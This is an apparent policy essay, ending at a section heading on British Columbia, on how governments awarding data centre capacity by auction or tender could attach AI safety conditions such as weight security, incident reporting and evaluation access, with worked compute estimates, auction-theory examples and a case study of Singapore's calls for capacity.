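# Attaching AI safety conditions to auctions and tenders for data centre capacity

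## The scarce capacity, who controls it and what it can train

A data centre is a building that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. AI companies use very large ones to train models and run them for customers. These sites now draw so much electricity that some governments ration the right to build them, and a few award that right by competition.

Suppose a government has 200 megawatts (MW) of electrical load to award, as Singapore has had, and more applicants than it can serve. It may ask the winners for money, efficient cooling or local jobs. A newer question is whether it could also ask for protection against the risks of the AI models that companies train on the site. The three main candidates are conditions on security, incident reporting and evaluation access. A security condition requires a company to guard its site and computers to a stated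 standard, above all against theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An incident-reporting condition requires the company to tell an authority promptly about events such as a break-in or a dangerous malfunction. An evaluation-access condition requires it to let a government or independent evaluator test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The government can demand any of these from every bidder (an eligibility condition), give points for it (a scored criterion) or write it into the winner's lease, licence or connection agreement (an award term).

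How much it can ask depends on what it holds that the applicants cannot easily get elsewhere.

### What the host controls

An AI data centre needs chips, electricity, a grid connection, land and permits. The host jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or province where the site stands, controls some of these much more than others. Nearly all hosts have no control over the chips, which a handful of companies design and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mostly makes. Hosts do control land and permits, though a national government may have to share that control with a town council. Their control over electricity falls between these two, because some hosts own the utility and others only regulate it.

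A region can have enough power stations and still lack room on the lines and transformers that would serve a particular plot. In Europe, this is often the obstacle to building. interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study from a European think tank, describes connection queues of several years and finds that grid availability and electricity prices increasingly decide where large AI sites go and how big they can be. The study puts the largest AI clusters at about 13 MW in 2019 and xAI's Colossus at 280 to 300 MW in 2025, roughly the demand of 250,000 European households. Europe's association of grid operators already models a digital load above roughly 50 to 100 MW at one connection point as relevant to the whole system.

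Most hosts hand out grid capacity without any competition. A company applies to the grid operator, which records the date, studies whether the local network can carry the load and quotes a price for any reinforcement. The earliest applicant has first claim, and if it drops out, the next one moves up. This procedure is simple and fairly hard to rig, but the grid operator can't tell from an application date whether the applicant can build, and where a place in the queue is cheap, applicants have a reason to hold several. Many projects are far from ready. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) cites a count by the market intelligence firm Currence, which found that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had yet to break ground by October. First-time builders account for almost half of the US pipeline by capacity.

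A queue also gives the host no opportunity to compare applicants. The host could still impose a safety condition on everyone who connects, but that would be ordinary regulation, and applicants would gain nothing by offering more. Competitive allocation provides that opportunity, because applicants compete for limited capacity on price, merit or both.

The applicant, however, may not be the company whose conduct the host cares about. According to The Week's *Data centers* (2026), Related Digital is behind a $16 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI at Saline, Michigan. Related Digital, a property company, is the operator, which owns or runs the data centre. Oracle is the tenant, which rents the space and sells computing power from it. OpenAI is the developer, which trains the AI model and need not hold a lease or a permit. (Property companies also call themselves developers, in a different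 sense.) Sometimes the chain is shorter. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion contract under which the London company Nscale is to supply computing power to Anthropic, which is both customer and developer.

Saline also suggests that a host's control over land can be limited. According to RenewEconomy's *Is Australia a good place for data centres?*, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land for the 1.4 gigawatt (GW) project. Two days later the company sued, arguing that a township with no industrial land could not entirely exclude a necessary use. The township settled within weeks, and residents received about $14 million in benefits, including money for the fire department and for preserving farmland. The state's utility regulator then approved the power contract, with conditions of its own. The township won its benefits from a weak bargaining position, since a court might have taken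 away its power to refuse.

### What a site of a given size can train

Safety conditions on 50 or 200 MW of capacity would be of little use if that were too little to train an advanced model. A rough calculation is enough to check whether it is.

Power usage effectiveness is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A 50 MW site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 therefore has 40 MW for equipment, and the other 10 MW goes to cooling and losses. Nvidia rates its eight-chip server for the H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip. A share of the networking and storage brings this to roughly 1.4 kW, so the site can hold about 28,500 H100s.

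An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a reasonable estimate is 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips perform about 1.1 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate they take about 100 days to reach 10^26 operations, a threshold regulators have used to identify the most advanced models.

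A second calculation supports the chip count. Processors use about 40% of a large AI cluster's power, according to an estimate by interface. On a 50 MW site that is 20 MW, enough to run about 28,600 H100s at their rated 700 watts each.

Newer chips reduce the time needed. Nvidia's GB300, widely used in 2026, needs about 2 kW including its share of the rack and network, but performs about 10^15 useful operations a second on the same assumptions. The site holds fewer of them, about 20,000, but reaches 10^26 operations in 58 days. If the processors got only 40% of the site's power, as in interface's estimate, it would take about 80 days. Arithmetic with fewer bits would reduce the time further.

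| Site | GB300-class chips | Days to 10^26, H100-class | Days to 10^26, GB300-class | Days to 1.5 × 10^27, GB300-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 20,000 | 100 | 58 | 870 |
| 200 MW | 80,000 | 25 | 14 | 220 |
| 1.4 GW | 560,000 | 4 | 2 | 31 |

These figures assume that every chip works on a single training run, which flatters the larger sites in particular.

Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance marks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article on how laboratories might pace their progress. He credits rapid progress in algorithms. The figure also covers the later, reinforcement-learning stage of training,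 according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a comment there, the user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute (the processing power used to train and run models), slightly less than the imaginary 50 MW site contains.

So an award of 50 MW is enough to train a model near the frontier, and 200 MW is ample, though it may not stay so. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models already took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that a bigger one, whose training the company has delayed to January 2027, might take 1.5 × 10^27. A 200 MW site would need more than seven months to train that bigger model, while one the size of Saline could finish in a month (see the last column of the table).

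Falling compute needs make it worthwhile for a host to attach conditions to even a modest award, but they also give developers more places to do the same work without conditions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A 5 MW site with GB300s would reach 10^25 in about two months. backslashN sees lower compute needs as really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and the same concern applies to a single host, which has far less reach than a treaty. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which could still be a good deal more than 10^26.

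Large sites also matter because one training run is a small part of what a developer does with its computers. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the 100-day run on H100s would cost about $200 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Such spending also covers experiments, other models and serving customers. A developer that could train its next model on 50 MW elsewhere, without conditions, would therefore still want the 200 MW on offer.

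### Whether power or chips run short first

A host sells access to power and land, so its influence depends on whether developers are short of them. A site with a live power connection is very valuable to companies that have chips but nowhere to run them. If chips are scarcer than sites, companies can choose among hosts for each batch, and each host has less bargaining power. Evidence from 2026 supports both possibilities.

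Morgan Stanley's analysts take the first view, writing in a report quoted by Bryant that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expect US data centres to fall about a third short, through 2028, of the electricity needed to run the chips they forecast will be sold. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October likewise described limits that now extend beyond chips to power, the grid, construction and funding. Nvidia's conduct also fits this view. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜), a Chinese summary of Bryant's column, reports that Nvidia warns investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results, and that it has provided a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's lease obligations to help get data centres built. Nvidia would have less reason to take on such a risk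 if it could sell every chip regardless of where it ended up.

TSMC, which makes the chips, disagrees. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October investors were worried about the power shortage that Morgan Stanley describes. TSMC answered that it had allowed for power supply, data centre construction and its customers' finances, had sent a team to the United States to check, and still found demand above supply, with 2027 likely to be tighter than 2026. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) notes that chip shares were falling sharply at the time, so TSMC had good reason to sound confident. RenewEconomy reaches the same conclusion as TSMC, citing estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips took about 9% of TSMC's most advanced production line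 in 2025 and 60% in 2026, with 90% projected for 2027. It also expects memory chips to stay short through 2027. On this view, a shortage of chips is holding up the 17 GW under construction in the United States.

Part of the disagreement is about place, because TSMC's output limits total capacity worldwide, whereas power shortages are local. OpenAI paused a data centre project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, and interface reports that the company cited high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty. More chips would not have solved either problem. A host with cheap power and an available grid connection can therefore be in demand even when chips are scarce, though perhaps less than its officials expect.

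The host's position looks somewhat better once timing is considered. A site awarded now may take years to build and connect, so bidders need to consider the market in 2028 or so. The case for chips as the tighter limit runs only through 2027, and TSMC is spending heavily to add production. If its new factories open on schedule and grid connections in Europe and the United States still take years, power is more likely than chips to be the constraint when the site opens. Forecasts for this industry have been poor, however, and this one assumes that financing will remain available. Bryant notes that borrowing costs are rising and lenders are becoming choosier about which projects they fund.

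## How auctions and scored tenders carry conditions

A host with capacity that companies want must choose how to award it, and that choice affects how much safety the host gets for the money it gives up. Suppose it has one 200 MW grid connection to award and three bidders, A, B and C. The winner pays a premium, which is a percentage on top of the standard electricity price. The host could choose the bidder offering the highest premium among those that pass a safety check, weigh premium and safety together, or fix the price and pick the best safety plan.

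### A price auction with eligibility conditions

Each bidder submits a premium and a file of evidence that it meets the host's requirements. Officials read the file first and mark it pass or fail. They then award the connection to the bidder with the highest premium among those that passed. If there is room for several projects, they move to the next-highest premium until the capacity runs out.

The auction or tender documents set out the safety condition, which is the same for every bidder. For example, the host might require a security plan approved by an outside auditor. It can also publish the draft contract, with its award terms, so that bidders price in the duties it imposes.

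Ireland's earlier renewable energy auctions ranked projects by price alone, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but bidders will now also have to show sound cybersecurity, responsible business conduct and an ability to deliver on time. The change stems from EU law. The European Commission's *Guidance on Article 26 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1735* (2026) explains that governments must apply such criteria to at least 30% of the renewable capacity they auction each year, or to 6 GW, and that cybersecurity must be a pass/fail test. Bidders submit a cybersecurity plan and update it as the project proceeds. This is meant to protect the electricity system, but the same procedure would also work for protecting AI model weights.

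Bidders gain nothing by exceeding a pass mark, so the host should expect them to offer only the minimum. If the host sets the pass mark too high, it may be left with one bidder, which has no reason to offer a good price.

The form of payment also affects whether the winner builds. A premium on electricity costs the winner nothing until the site draws power, so a speculator can promise a high premium and build only if the market turns out well. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2002) describes a US government experiment in which companies bid for oil tracts by offering a share of future revenue. Speculators won with very high royalty rates and left most of the fields undeveloped. At a rate of 80%, a field had to return more than five times its production cost to be worth developing. An up-front payment, or a minimum bill that the winner owes whether or not it builds, would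 remove much of the incentive to bid this way.

### A scored tender

In a scored tender, each bidder submits a premium together with a safety offer, which might state the security standard it will meet, how quickly it will report incidents and what access evaluators will have. Assessors convert the safety offer into points, using a published guide, and the bid with the highest total wins. A simple scoring rule is

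S = (1 − w)P + wQ

where S is the total, P is price points, Q is safety points and w is the safety weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the highest premium earns 100 price points and the others earn points in proportion.

| Bidder | Premium | P | Q | S at w = 0.3 | S at w = 0.4 | S at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 20 | **76** | 68 | 52 |
| B | 20% | 66.7 | 80 | 70.7 | **72** | 74.7 |
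| C | 12% | 40 | 100 | 58 | 64 | **76** |

A wins until w passes about 0.36. B scores 33.3 points lower than A on price and 60 points higher on safety, so it overtakes A once 60w exceeds 33.3(1 − w). B wins until w reaches about 0.57, and C wins above that.

B also wins a price auction with a minimum safety score of 60, because A falls below the minimum and B outbids C. Either way, the host accepts a premium of 20% instead of 30%, giving up 10 percentage points to get a site that scores 80 rather than 20.

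A weight of 36% is high by the standards of European energy auctions. Under the European Commission guidance, governments that score bids on sustainability and resilience normally give those criteria a combined weight of 15% to 30%. A would still win at 30%, so a host that chose a weight from that range could run a scored tender and get the same winner as in a plain price auction. Under the guidance, governments also don't have to apply the criteria if doing so would raise the auction's cost, or cut its revenue, by more than about 15%, whereas the host in the example loses a third of its premium.

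If price points are awarded relative to the highest bid, a losing bid can change who wins. At w = 0.6, C beats B by 76 to 74.7, and A has no chance. But if A withdraws, B's premium becomes the highest and earns 100 price points, C's earns 60, and B wins by 88 to 84. A company could therefore help an affiliate by entering or withdrawing a hopeless bid. The host can prevent this by fixing the scale in advance, for example by awarding 100 points for a 30% premium regardless of the other bids.

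With a fixed scale, bidders also know exactly how much safety is worth. At w = 0.4, one safety point counts for as much as 0.2 percentage points of premium. Suppose A could raise its safety score from 20 to 60 at a cost equal to 0.1 percentage points of premium per point, and that each further point would cost more than 0.2. A would raise its score to 60, cut its premium to 26% and beat B by 76 to 72. The host would get a site that scores 60 on safety and give up only four percentage points of premium. A minimum score of 60 would have drawn the same bid from A. The totals in the table don't account for how bidders would respond to the rule.

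Some buyers avoid weights. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) describes a rule that ranks offers by price divided by quality. A host is selling, so it would multiply the premium by safety points, which gives A 600, B 1,600 and C 1,200. Officials then don't have to agree on w, but the price of a safety point differs from bid to bid, and they may find it hard to explain what they paid for safety.

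Most of the economic theory concerns governments that buy, but it also applies to a host that sells, because a premium paid to the host is a negative price. In *Properties of scoring auctions*, Asker and Cantillon (2008) consider bidders that differ both in their basic costs and in how cheaply they can improve quality. If v(Q) is the value the scoring rule gives to quality Q, and c(Q) is a bidder's cost of supplying it, the bidder does best to choose the Q that maximises v(Q) − c(Q), whoever its rivals are, and then compete on price alone.

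They also prove that a buyer does better with a scored auction than with a minimum standard and an auction on price alone, provided the scoring rule reflects what the buyer values. A minimum standard leads every bidder to supply the same quality, even one that could have supplied much higher quality at little extra cost. A score lets each bidder choose the quality level at which it can make its strongest offer. This strengthens the runner-up's offer too, so the winner has to offer more to beat it.

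Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, found that a buyer can gain more by rewarding quality slightly less than it is worth to the buyer. With a full reward, companies that are good at quality can win easily and keep much of the benefit as profit, whereas a smaller reward makes them compete harder on price. The buyer has to commit to the rule in advance, because once the bids are in, it would rather score quality at its full value. A host that cares far more about safety than revenue has little to gain from under-rewarding safety.

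These results depend on the buyer being able to write quality into a contract and enforce it, as Asker and Cantillon stress. They also assume that a good enough price can make up for somewhat lower quality, which a host may not accept for some safety measures. If a site is so poorly guarded that a competent thief could copy the model weights, no premium compensates the people the stolen model might harm, so the host has good reason to set a minimum security standard.

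### Selection on merit without a price

The host can also fix the charge itself and invite only plans. A committee compares them against published criteria and picks the best. Safety can be one criterion among several or the main one, and the winner's promises then become award terms. Economists call this a "beauty contest", seldom as a compliment. (Asker and Cantillon use the term for a competition that includes price but keeps the buyer's preferences secret. In one sealed-bid version they find it strictly worse than a scored auction, because bidders have to guess what the buyer wants.)

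Binmore and Klemperer, who led the academic team that advised Britain on its 2000 auction of mobile-phone licences, strongly favour auctions. They argue that bids give the government information it could not otherwise get, because a company can write anything in a business plan but commits its money when it bids. Merit criteria are hard to define and judge, which leads to suspicions of favouritism and to lawsuits, as in Spain and Sweden. A beauty contest can also give away a valuable asset for very little. In the example, C would win a contest judged on safety alone, and the government would forgo even the 12% premium that C was willing to pay.

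Binmore and Klemperer's first argument is weaker for AI safety than for telephones. An auction selects the company that expects to earn the most from the site, but those earnings leave out most of the harm a stolen or dangerous model could do to other people. Binmore and Klemperer do accept quality requirements if governments think them through beforehand and state them clearly, as Britain did when it required licence holders to cover 80% of the population by 2007. They object to criteria such as creativity, which nobody can define in a contract or enforce. By that test, a government could require an annual audit by a named body, but probably not "a strong safety culture".

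Binmore and Klemperer argue that a lump sum already paid is a sunk cost and doesn't change which later investments are profitable. They were answering the complaint that high prices leave phone companies less to invest in their networks, and they concede that a company short of capital might be an exception. The same reasoning applies to data centre companies, which may object that a high price leaves them less to spend on safety. It also implies that a cheap site would not make a company spend more on safety unless the contract required it.

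Merit selection makes more sense when few companies compete. Binmore and Klemperer accept that structured negotiation may be better when there are too few bidders or when it costs a lot to give them the information they need. A small jurisdiction with one suitable site and two interested companies may well be in that position.

### Choosing among the three kinds of condition

A requirement makes a good eligibility condition if the host would not give it up at any price, officials can check it before the award, and enough bidders can meet it. A basic security standard is the obvious candidate. The European Commission advises governments to consider awarding points instead where a pass/fail test would exclude suppliers that find compliance particularly difficult or costly.

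Scored criteria are more useful when safety above the minimum has value and the host doesn't know how much companies can provide, because the host can learn this from the bids. Security beyond the basic standard is an example, since some bidders will already have much of it in place.

Award terms are best for conduct that begins after the competition. A bidder can't show in advance that it will report a break-in within a day, and evaluators can't test a model that nobody has trained yet. The host can write the same term for such duties into every draft contract and leave the duties out of the score.

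When a requirement applies also determines who pays for it. If bidders must have a certified security programme on the day they apply, every bidder pays for one, including the losers. In *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024) study competitions with such up-front costs and find that, under the best rule that treats bidders alike, quality falls as the number of bidders rises. Each company has a smaller chance of recovering its investment, so it invests less. A host can reduce the problem by asking bidders for a credible plan and requiring the certificate from the winner before switching on the power.

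Any promise that earned points should become an award term, or bidders will promise whatever scores best. The host should make each safety promise binding separately. Asker and Cantillon suggest that where costs are uncertain, the buyer should hold the winner only to its total score, so that the winner can adjust the mix. That is sensible for road building, where American highway authorities pay more for early completion and less for late. But under the same rule, a data centre winner whose security costs had risen could pay a slightly higher premium and guard the model weights less well.

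A host can combine a minimum standard, points for exceeding it and common award terms. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar system for approving AI models, in which a regulator sets a compliance threshold and rewards the companies that exceed it by more than their peers. In their tests, this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with baseline methods. However, their regulator can measure how compliant a model is, while officials awarding a grid connection would usually have much less evidence.

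### Common weaknesses and how to limit them

Promises that nobody can check are the most serious difficulty. A company that intends to skimp on safety expects lower costs, so it can offer a higher premium than an honest rival. Manelli and Vincent (1992), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, showed that when only sellers know the quality of their offers, ordinary auctions typically give the buyer the lowest quality. The remedy is for buyers to give credit only for evidence. The Commission's guidance lists several levels of proof for cybersecurity plans, from a company's own declaration to independent audits, certificates and official inspections. Ireland will accept a self-declaration at the auction stage for its business-conduct condition, according to a summary on Mondaq. This keeps bidding costs low, but a self-declaration wouldn't distinguish a well-guarded AI site from a poorly guarded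 one.

The host can't check some qualities until long after the award, and for these it may do better to weaken competition on price. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, finds that under fairly mild conditions the best design is then an auction that restricts bids. A host could, for example, cap the premium at 20% and choose among the bidders that offer the maximum by comparing the safety qualities it can check. Manelli and Vincent found that in some settings the buyer should make take-it-or-leave-it offers to one supplier after another instead of holding an auction. Neither approach stops a dishonest company from breaking its commitments, so the contract still needs inspections and penalties.

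Criteria that reward experience favour incumbents, which have already paid for their security teams and certificates. The recitals to the EU's rules, reproduced in Europalov's *Fornybar energi-auksjoner* (2025), warn that demanding too much proof that a bidder can deliver may keep out smaller companies and new entrants. Rewarding experience can still be worthwhile. Andreyanov and colleagues cite a case in Italy where price-only auctions for electricity works led to long blackouts and were followed by a scored auction that counted past performance. A host that rewards experience can let a newcomer rely on an experienced partner's record or on an independent review of its plans. It could also reserve part of the capacity for new entrants, as Britain did with one of its phone licences, while holding them to the same minimum standard.

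Official discretion can decide a close contest. At w = 0.4, B beats A by 72 to 68, but if an assessor gives B 69 safety points instead of 80, A wins. The host can reduce favouritism by publishing the weights and a detailed scoring guide before bids arrive, using independent safety assessors who don't see the prices, and publishing the assessors' reasons. Lobbyists will then concentrate on the rules. Binmore and Klemperer recall that one major bidder employed two Nobel prizewinners to look for arguments against a design meant to attract new competitors. The agency in charge kept the design until a fifth licence made it unnecessary. A host can expect similar pressure over what counts as a safety point, and an open consultation at least puts the companies' arguments on record.

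Governments also like to give points for goals such as jobs, clean power and local suppliers. If safety is one of six goals that share a 30% weight equally, it gets 5%. B's 60-point lead over A on safety then adds only 3 points to its total, while A's higher premium is worth 23. A bidder could also make up for weak security by hiring more local staff. The host can avoid this by moving its essential requirements into eligibility conditions and award terms and scoring only one or two qualities beyond price. If it scores more than that, it should at least set a separate minimum for safety, so that points earned elsewhere can't compensate for a failure there.

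## Singapore's calls for data centre capacity

Singapore has twice awarded data centre capacity on the merits of companies' plans, with no price bid among the published criteria. These competitions, officially called "calls for application", are run by the Economic Development Board (EDB), which works to attract investors, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media.

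### From the pause to the second call

In 2019 the government told the industry it was pausing the growth of data centres, which use a lot of land, water and energy and add to the country's carbon emissions, as EDB explained when the pause ended. Singapore's shortage of capacity has benefited Malaysia, among others, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators*.

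Building resumed with a pilot call in July 2022, which drew more than 20 proposals. A year later, EDB and IMDA provisionally awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The reasons listed in EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023) include liquid cooling, new submarine cables, computing power for AI and economic commitments beyond the sites.

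The agencies hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but took three years. Construction was also slow. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, used its pilot award for a 20 MW site whose first phase was due to open in 2026, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*. With a similar delay, safety terms a host wrote today would first apply to models from about 2029.

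The second call opened on 1 December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer. Companies had until 5 December to register their interest, according to IMDA's *Call for Application*, and until 31 March 2026 to submit proposals, according to *Singapore's second data centre call for application* (2026), a summary by the law firm Withers.

### What applicants had to offer

The table compares the criteria for the pilot call, from IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), with those for the second call, from EDB's fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025).

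| Criterion | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness | Fixed: 1.3 or better | Fixed: 1.25 or better |
| Green Mark, Singapore's certificate for efficient buildings | Fixed: Platinum grade | Fixed: Platinum grade, 2024 edition |
| Green energy | Proposals invited, no minimum | Fixed: at least 50% from eligible sources |
| Strategic value | Judged: regional hub, international connectivity | Judged: "trusted hub" for AI and other technology, connectivity, resilience |
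| Economic contribution | Judged: investment, spending, other business activities | Judged: the same, plus training and benefits to local industry |

Both calls also required applicants to show that they would use efficient computing equipment. The second call refers them to a new national standard for such equipment.

The green-energy minimum is probably the most demanding of the fixed requirements. EDB lists biomethane, low-carbon ammonia and hydrogen, fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels on the building as examples of eligible sources. Several of these cost much more than natural gas, which fuels most of Singapore's power stations. The Green Mark certificate is an award term, so only the winners have to obtain it.

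EDB says it assesses applications "holistically" on their strategic, economic and environmental merits, and the fact sheet gives no weights. Officials can therefore credit an unusual offer that a points table would not cover, but applicants have to guess what the agencies value most. If Singapore added AI safety to the list without giving it a weight, many companies would probably spend their money on something more visible than better security.

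### The result

On 21 August 2026 the agencies provisionally allocated 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC), chosen from more than 20 proposals, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). All four sites will be on Jurong Island, where the state's industrial landlord, JTC, is developing a low-carbon data centre park. The winners promised to exceed the minimum sustainability requirements. EDB and IMDA will review the need for another call in 18 to 24 months (February to August 2028), but they haven't promised to hold one.

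All four winners of the August awards are colocation companies, which rent space to customers that bring their own computers. STT GDC (2026) describes its planned site as designed for AI and other advanced computing. The pilot's winners included Microsoft and ByteDance, which train AI models themselves, so a safety condition could have applied to them directly. A condition on the August awards would apply to an AI developer only through its contract with the operator or a tenant.

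The two calls offer some evidence of how much applicants will accept. The second had a stricter efficiency limit and a new green-energy minimum but still drew at least five proposals for every award. However, demand for AI computing had grown between the calls and more than twice as much capacity was on offer, so the stricter terms may have deterred some companies without a visible drop in the number of proposals. An operator can also meet a green-energy requirement by paying for the energy, whereas to provide evaluation access it would need the cooperation of whoever trains the models.

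### No published safety condition

Neither call's published criteria address the risks of AI models. They set no AI security standard and don't require incident reporting or access for model evaluations. The closest they come is the phrase "trusted hub", which the fact sheet doesn't define. An applicant could offer to protect model weights under that heading, and officials could give it credit, but outsiders wouldn't know how much. The call does ask for resilience, though this mainly concerns keeping digital services running. Withers reports that applicants must also show how they would use AI to operate the data centre, for example to predict faults or adjust the cooling, but this doesn't concern the safety of the models that customers train there.

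IMDA's public page on the call refers readers to the fact sheet, which gives interested companies an email address, so any more detailed instructions probably went to applicants privately. Those instructions could well have included questions about security. But EDB and IMDA didn't mention security among the highlights of the winning proposals in either 2023 or 2026, so it probably didn't decide either competition.

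### Security rules in general law

Singapore deals with data centre security mainly through rules that apply whether or not a company has won capacity in a call. Until recently, these rules were largely voluntary. IMDA publishes advisory guidelines for cloud services and data centres that cover risks such as technical misconfigurations, fires and cyberattacks, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's statement *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026).

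A 2024 amendment to the Cybersecurity Act went further by making companies responsible for the cybersecurity of digital infrastructure that is "foundational to our economy or way of life", as Mothership (2024) reported when the government introduced it. The relevant provisions had not yet come into force when the law firm CMS published its briefing, *Singapore’s proposed Digital Infrastructure Act*.

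Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It creates two licences, one for security and one for operating a data centre, and takes effect on a date the minister will set.

The security licence is compulsory for data centres that serve other companies and have at least 10 MW of power for computing equipment, and for cloud providers that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet the thresholds, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The four new sites will too. Licence holders must protect their services against physical and digital attack, prepare recovery plans and notify IMDA of certain cybersecurity incidents and disruptions. The detailed requirements are still to come, and IMDA will base them on its advisory guidelines of February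 2025, according to w.media's *Singapore’s Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces S$1 million fine under new licensing regime*.

Singapore will therefore soon require security measures and incident reporting at its large commercial data centres, without having used a competition to get them. But the government designed these rules to prevent outages, and the theft of an AI model might not cause one. The ministry's examples of outages include a cooling failure in October 2023 that led to 2.5 million failed payment and cash-machine transactions.

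The rules also leave out much of the equipment that matters most for AI. MDDI told the industry in its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) that a colocation operator's duties will not cover customer-owned equipment beyond its control. At the four new sites, an operator would have to protect the building and its own systems, but not the customers' servers that might hold model weights. A company also doesn't need the security licence for a data centre it uses solely for its own internal purposes, so an AI laboratory could train models in its own building without one. However, Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) counts a loss of data confidentiality as an impairment of the service, which might allow IMDA to make the theft of model weights from an operator's or cloud provider's systems a reportable incident.

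### How promises become licence conditions

Nearly all data centres with at least 3 MW for computing equipment must hold the operating licence. Its main purpose is energy efficiency, but it also gives IMDA a way to enforce what companies promised in a call for capacity. The ministry says strategic, economic and green-energy commitments made in exchange for new capacity can become licence conditions.

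IMDA has the legal power to attach any conditions it chooses to all licences, a class of licences or a single company's licence. It can change them later, normally with at least 28 days' notice. A company can appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. IMDA could probably turn a promise to meet an AI security standard into a licence condition, particularly if the applicant had offered it as part of its contribution to a trusted hub.

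Operators must report on their compliance, normally once a year, and IMDA can require an audit. If an operator breaks a condition, IMDA can fine it up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. It can also suspend or revoke the licence, or reduce the load the site may use. A reduction is a more credible threat than closure, because an operator that lost 10 of its 50 MW would lose income while most of its customers stayed online. When the broken promise is economic or strategic, IMDA must consider EDB's opinion before acting against the licence. EDB helped select the winners and wants the promised benefits, but it may prefer leniency because it also has to attract the next investor.

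The licence also affects how much computing an award allows, because it defines capacity as the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. If the August awards use the same definition, a 50 MW site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 could draw 62.5 MW in total and hold about 25,000 GB300s. That is a quarter more GB300s than the earlier estimate for a site drawing 50 MW in total, and would cut the time to reach 10^26 operations from 58 days to about 46.

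### The second route to capacity

EDB describes the call as the "primary mechanism" for allocating capacity, but it also runs the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. This is for companies with "uniquely differentiated value propositions" that can deliver "transformative and outsized" benefits to Singapore. They approach EDB directly, and the fact sheet gives no deadline, capacity limit or efficiency standard for the scheme. Under the new law, IMDA may similarly allocate limited capacity without a competition to companies whose business is likely to be of significant economic or strategic importance.

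If the next call required evaluation access, a leading AI developer that objected could go to EDB instead and offer a large research laboratory in return for capacity without the condition. Few other applicants could match that offer, so the requirement would bind mostly companies with less bargaining power, and the developer whose models most needed testing might escape it.

One advantage of direct negotiation is that a government and a single developer could agree in detail on who tests which models and when, which is hard to specify for 20 unknown applicants. But without a rival bidder, the government could insist on those terms only if it were willing to turn down a very attractive investment.

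A developer could also avoid the condition by renting space in an existing data centre. Singapore has more than 1.6 GW of capacity, according to Lee, and the 200 MW awarded in August is about an eighth of that. The ministry says conditions based on economic and clean-energy commitments generally don't apply to existing data centres, and a safety promise made in a call presumably wouldn't apply to them either.

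IMDA could address both problems by putting a basic safety condition in the licence of every large data centre, however the operator got its capacity, and using the call to reward companies that offer more. Existing operators would probably resist, because they would have to meet a new requirement without getting any capacity in return. During the debate on the bill, the MPs Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether its requirements could drive investment to Singapore's regional rivals.

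## British Columbia's competition for electricity

The Canadian province of British Columbia awards electricity to data centres through a competition scored on criteria with published weights. BC Hydro, the province-owned utility, runs the competition and sells the winners their electricity. The province first had to release BC Hydro from a legal duty to serve every qualifying customer.

### The duty to serve

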